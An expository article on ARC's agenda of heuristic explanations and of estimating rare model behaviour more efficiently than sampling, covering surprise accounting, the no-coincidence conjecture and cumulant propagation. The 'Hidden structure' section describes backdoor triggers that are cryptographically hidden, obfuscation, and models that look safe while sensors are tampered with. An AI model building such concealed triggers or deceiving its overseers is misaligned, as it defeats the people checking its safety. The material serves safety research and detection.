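Gross allows one exception for deployed models, a proof that is nearly brute force. It runs the model but treats a few very similar inputs as one. For example, a model may respond in almost the same way to a word with and without a capital letter. Gross expects that most explanations more complicated than this would make the bound worthless. Merging similar inputs would still leave far too many prompts to run. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and even if every token had ten interchangeable variants, 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ different prompts would remain.

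## What if good behaviour rests on an absence of structure?

A network may behave well because it has no structure that would make it behave badly. For example, the leftover errors in the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers mostly cancel, but a proof has to assume the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because proof is too strict a standard.

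A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network could interact, even those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. For example, image classifiers contain neurons that detect curves, and a curve detector in a later layer may rely on one in an earlier layer. To prove from this connection that the later neuron responds to curves, we would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the earlier one's signal. Researchers who study such circuits usually assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

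Mathematicians have the same difficulty with the digits of π. Each digit seems to make up a tenth of the expansion, as if the digits were random. ARC lists this among the facts that appear true because of a lack of structure but that we seem unable to prove. Another is the Collatz conjecture. If we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we always seem to reach 1.

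### Heuristic explanations

ARC's alternative is the *heuristic explanation*, an argument that gives a best guess by assuming no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, we can treat the digits of π as random and estimate that a tenth of them are 7s. If someone then finds a pattern in the digits, we revise the estimate, whereas a proof stays valid whatever else we learn.

The most important default is the *presumption of independence*, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu wrote a 2022 paper about it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one output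 in 10¹⁸, so we would need around 10¹⁸ runs of the model to observe a catastrophe. We can instead estimate the three separate chances from about 3 million runs and multiply them. But if the three conditions have a common cause, they may always occur together, and then the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

We argued this way earlier when we estimated that a random 3-SAT formula with 6,000 clauses almost certainly has no solution. A network that misbehaves only on a solution to that formula is therefore almost certainly safe, however long a proof of this would be. The argument depends on nobody having arranged the clauses. If someone picked a secret solution and kept only clauses that it satisfies, the estimate is wrong and the network is unsafe.

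While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC uses *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and

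total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts how many things in the explanation just happened to work out. It corresponds to a proof's length, and the second term corresponds to the gap between a proved bound and the truth. Both are in bits, so we can add them.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs go into two halves, each with seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. Some of the wires also have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

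Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could just as well have been FALSE, so each carries 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3) bits. This explanation is far from a proof, because under it we would expect 64 of the 256 outputs to be FALSE.

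Next, we compare each wire in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Noting this pattern costs 15 bits. It means that the two halves start with exactly opposite values. If two corresponding gates are of different kinds, their outputs are still opposite, and if they are of the same kind, the relationship disappears on average. The correlation therefore halves at each layer, from −1 to −1/2, −1/4 and finally −1/8. The final gate outputs FALSE only if both of its inputs are false, which now has probability

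1/4 × (1 − 1/8) = 0.21875,

so it outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125.

In the last pattern, which takes 7 bits, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
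| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The whole circuit is "F or not F" for a random formula F, so it is an instance of the same general law as the long formula "ρ or not ρ". For a circuit of this design with N inputs, where N is a power of two, the full explanation takes 3N − 1 bits, compared with 2ᴺ bits for no explanation. With 1,024 inputs, that is 3,071 bits instead of 2¹⁰²⁴.

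The figures depend partly on convention, since the 1 bit for the final gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. But surprise accounting also helps us judge when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that could otherwise have gone either way, so we have no reason to expect an explanation with less surprise. If the circuit had computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating its outputs as random.

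### Coincidences and reasons

One reason to expect surprising behaviour to have an explanation is the mathematician Timothy Gowers's *no-coincidence principle*, the idea that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates this with π. If the digit 3 made up 11% of π's digits instead of 10%, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, though not necessarily to prove it.

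Prime numbers provide a real example. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this pattern, which is known as Chebyshev's bias, but the proof that ARC mentions assumes forms of the Riemann hypothesis stronger than the original.

If the principle holds, a system's good behaviour has an explanation whether or not it is surprising. If almost any system of its kind would behave well, the default estimate already predicts the good behaviour. Otherwise the good behaviour is surprising, and some structure explains it.

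### ARC's conjecture

Gowers's principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC proposed a precise version about *reversible* circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Each circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property:

1. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits are free.
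2. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. So we expect about 2ⁿ such outputs.
3. Treating the outputs as independent, the probability that there are none is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, this chance is about 2 to the power of −1.5 million. ARC suggests circuits with n² layers, each with n randomly connected gates on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2 to the power of 232,000 such circuits, so if each had only this chance, we would not expect any to have the property. Some do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, which turns n zeros into n ones. The estimate is wrong there because the circuit has obvious structure.

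ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that every circuit with property P has structure that we can point out briefly. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a circuit and a piece of text, the *advice*, and either accepts or rejects, such that:

1. For every circuit with property P, V accepts some advice of polynomial length.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice.

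Two earlier versions failed. ARC first considered ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property of always outputting 1. But many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, so the property isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few random inputs. ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling fails here because a violation may be too rare to find, but ordinary random circuits still don't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems.

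### The connection with NP and coNP

V doesn't have to be a proof checker. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept all such circuits that have P, and noting that the first n bits stay the same should be enough. V may then also accept the 63% that lack P, because circuits of this kind are a tiny share of all circuits.

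If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. A circuit without P always has a short certificate, namely an input that violates the property. To see that certificates for P would be just as powerful as certificates of unsatisfiability, take any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. We construct a reversible circuit C that works on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

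- If D(x) = 1, C leaves everything unchanged.
- If D(x) = 0, C flips every bit of z.

C is reversible, because applying it twice restores the input. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So C has property P exactly when no x gives D(x) = 1, which means that D is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" at this point, which is a slip. Unsatisfiability is the coNP-complete problem, and it is the one that ARC's claim needs.)

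ARC therefore describes the conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP. It suspects that, if the conjecture is true, standard set theory can neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having P by pure chance. Even then, ARC thinks someone might find a specific verifier that very likely works.

### Making the verifier stricter

De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, we can raise the 99% figure for circuits without P as close to 100% as we like. We call a circuit an exception if it lacks P but V still accepts some advice for it.

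1. Every exception has a short certificate, consisting of the accepted advice and an input that violates P. Recognising exceptions is therefore a problem in NP.
2. Recognising circuits without P is NP-complete. So a fast program f can translate any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is an exception.
3. A new verifier accepts C only if V accepts advice for both C and f(C).
4. If C has P, it isn't an exception, so f(C) has P too, and suitable advice exists for both.
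5. If C is an exception, f(C) lacks P. The new verifier then accepts C only if f(C) is an exception as well.

De Bona's extra assumption, Reduction-Regularity, is that we can always choose the translation so that V rejects at least some fixed share δ of these translated circuits. Each round then removes at least that share of the remaining exceptions. With δ = 10%, 44 rounds would reduce them from 1% to less than 0.01%. But each round makes the verifier slower and the advice longer, and De Bona's bound on their growth is exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions we tolerate. The construction therefore does not show that NP = coNP.

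De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false. In the post's discussion, ARC researchers replied that the stronger version seemed plausible and wouldn't much reduce their confidence, though they saw no clear reason why Reduction-Regularity should hold.

Refuting the conjecture would be a major result, and proving it looks no easier. If NP = coNP, some verifier recognises property P perfectly, so the conjecture is true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that P ≠ NP.

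### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a first step towards extending the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. A property of a network can be a surprising coincidence only if a random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide random networks do this only with certain activation functions, the nonlinear functions that units apply to their inputs.

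Suppose that the values at one layer for two different inputs have correlation k. If we write the activation function σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, the correlation at the next layer is

(a₀² + 1!·a₁²k + 2!·a₂²k² + 3!·a₃²k³ + ...) / (average of σ²).

The coefficient a₀ is the average value of the activation function σ for a standard Gaussian input. If a₀ is not zero, even uncorrelated inputs become correlated. For ReLU units, a correlation of 0 becomes 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer and 0.49 after two, and it approaches 1 with more layers. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats all inputs almost alike, so it would not be very surprising if its outputs shared some property. For tanh, a₀ is zero, and we can make it zero for ReLU by subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from the output of each unit. The correlations then shrink towards zero from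 layer to layer if the network is wide enough for its depth.

For such networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose the property that no input in a given set produces an output with only negative numbers. If the conjecture is true, they would take it as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

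### Separating structure from random detail

Even if the structure always exists, we need a way to write it down. ARC's best guess is to use compression and the idea of sophistication, which counts an object's structure but not its random detail. In the Boolean circuit, the structure is the form "F or not F", which a short program can specify. The 21 random choices that make up F are detail, and we don't need them to know the output is always TRUE.

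We would look for a simple set in which a trained network's weights are typical. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimator only has to work for most members of that set. ARC describes this strategy as turning worst cases into average ones.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity or sophistication in general, and neither measure takes running time into account. ARC therefore also considers versions that allow only programs that finish within a time limit. Suppose a short program prints a million bits, but only after running for a billion years. The bits are highly structured if there is no time limit, but to anyone with only a day they may be indistinguishable from random bits, and a heuristic explanation should then treat them as random.

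### Competing with sampling

The usual way to estimate how often a model does something is to run it on random inputs. This works badly for catastrophes, which we hope are too rare to turn up in any sample. In 2025 ARC adopted the goal of doing at least as well as sampling by analysing the weights instead. Its *matching sampling principle* is roughly that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, such that:

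1. With the explanation, the estimator takes no longer than running the network on N random inputs, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is no larger than that of the average over N random inputs.
3. It is *mechanistic*, which means that it deduces its estimate from the structure of the network.

The explanation must be at most proportional in length to the weights. It doesn't have to be readable by people, and ARC expects that it often won't be.

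This form has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to predict the average output for a given context, and we judge it on randomly chosen contexts. The explanation can't list all the answers, because there are far too many contexts.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *Competing with sampling* explains the idea with an example. A network takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. We have an argument that its average output is 0, and then we run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because there is no known structural reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100. A higher mechanistic estimate would require an explanation of why the output is always 1.

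This approach can keep up with sampling because an explanation can point out the reason for a difference that sampling is slow to detect. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits seems likely to output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. By the no-coincidence principle, a difference too large to be chance has a reason. For example, only ten of the input bits may matter, and the circuit may output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation identifies the ten bits, and the estimator checks the combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it assumes 50% for the rest and still does slightly better than sampling.

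### Results for random networks

By 2025 ARC had mechanistic methods that were competitive with sampling on several random problems, such as estimating what share of all assignments satisfies a random formula. The largest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called *cumulant propagation* to estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights on Gaussian inputs, without running any input through the network.

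1. Start with the exact distribution of the inputs.
2. Describe the values at each layer by their *cumulants* up to some order K. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian.
3. At each weight matrix, calculate how the multiplication changes the cumulants.
4. At each layer of activation functions, approximate the new cumulants with a truncated series.
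5. At the output, report the average.

The method leaves out nearly all cumulants above order K. This works because different units in a wide random network are only weakly related, so the higher-order relationships between them are tiny.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of width n with fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the method needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, if ε is small enough. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem is about the average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network.

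The experiments used ReLU networks 256 units wide and compared the methods at equal computation. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling. With four, they had between a hundredth and a tenth. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

The method is particularly good at estimating the chance of rare events. Wu and colleagues set the last layer to output whether a value exceeded 3, and gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of around two in a million, its typical error was below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would miss such an event about 99% of the time. Developers might use estimates like these to train a model to avoid a disaster that has never occurred in testing.

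The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods still break down as networks get deeper, and invites contestants to improve them by any means, including sampling. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to be mechanistic, but the results of the contest's first phase, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, did not support this. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of published entries, describes a new mechanistic estimator that cut the squared error of ARC's third-order method by 77%. On the same networks, the estimator's error was still about eight times that of a method that runs the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs.

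The second phase, which closed in October, had wider and shallower networks than the first, with 16 layers of 1,024 units each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). These networks should suit mechanistic methods better. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of these methods depends on depth divided by width, and that ratio is one-eighth of what it was in the first phase.

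### Hidden structure

A heuristic explanation is only as good as the search for structure that produced it, and some structure may be impossible to find in a model's final weights. For example, let G be a function that stretches 256 secret bits into 512 random-looking ones. Suppose someone adds a rule to a model that makes it misbehave if the prompt contains a string x with G(x) = y, where y is a fixed 512-bit string.

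G has at most 2²⁵⁶ different outputs out of 2⁵¹² possible strings, so if y is random, the chance that any trigger exists is at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. In that case the model is safe because y has no connection with G, and the default estimate is right. If someone computed y by applying G to a secret string, that string is a trigger. For a good function G, cryptographers expect that no fast algorithm can distinguish the two cases from y alone.

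Program obfuscation extends this problem from one string to a whole model. ARC worries about the kind called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which would disguise any two programs of the same size and behaviour so that no fast algorithm could tell them apart.

Structure can also be hard to see when nobody has hidden it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), whatever a is. These composites pass for a different reason, which the calculation doesn't show. Better tests can separate the two cases, but mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before they found one. Similarly, a model could predict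 the same good-looking sensor readings when all is well and when someone has tampered with the sensors, and we could have no practical way to tell which reason applies.

ARC's answer is to watch the model during training. Whoever computed y from a secret string had that string at the time, and a record of the process would contain it. Similarly, an explaining algorithm would run alongside training and add to the explanation whenever the model acquires new structure. ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle gives this algorithm about as much time as training takes. If the two took equally long, the total computing time would be twice that of training alone.

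The explanation may contain claims that nobody can check from the weights. Suppose a training procedure tries many random settings and keeps the one with the most unusual behaviour. Someone who watched the training knows that the result is a fluke, but can't always show this briefly. An estimate based on their explanation is then only as reliable as the record of the training, whereas a proof can be checked without trusting such a record.

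### What ARC cannot yet do

The published guarantees apply to networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another by minimising the estimated error instead of the error on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because those guarantees don't cover trained weights. ARC says that good estimates are hard to obtain even for tiny trained networks. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second set of weights.

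For random networks, we don't know whether mechanistic methods can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or as the allowed error shrinks while width stays fixed. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder, because their reuse of the same weights creates more opportunities for structure to arise by chance.

The inputs are a further problem because real prompts don't follow a Gaussian distribution or any other known formula, and nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because, apart from possible data poisoning, nothing has optimised the world's data to look good to us or deceive us, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to us and perhaps to deceive us. ARC has spent very little time on concrete methods for modelling real inputs.

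Finally, estimating the chance of catastrophe requires a mathematical definition of catastrophe. The ARC researcher who described the agenda in 2026 considers this the agenda's most neglected part and expects it will be years before ARC can test techniques for it.
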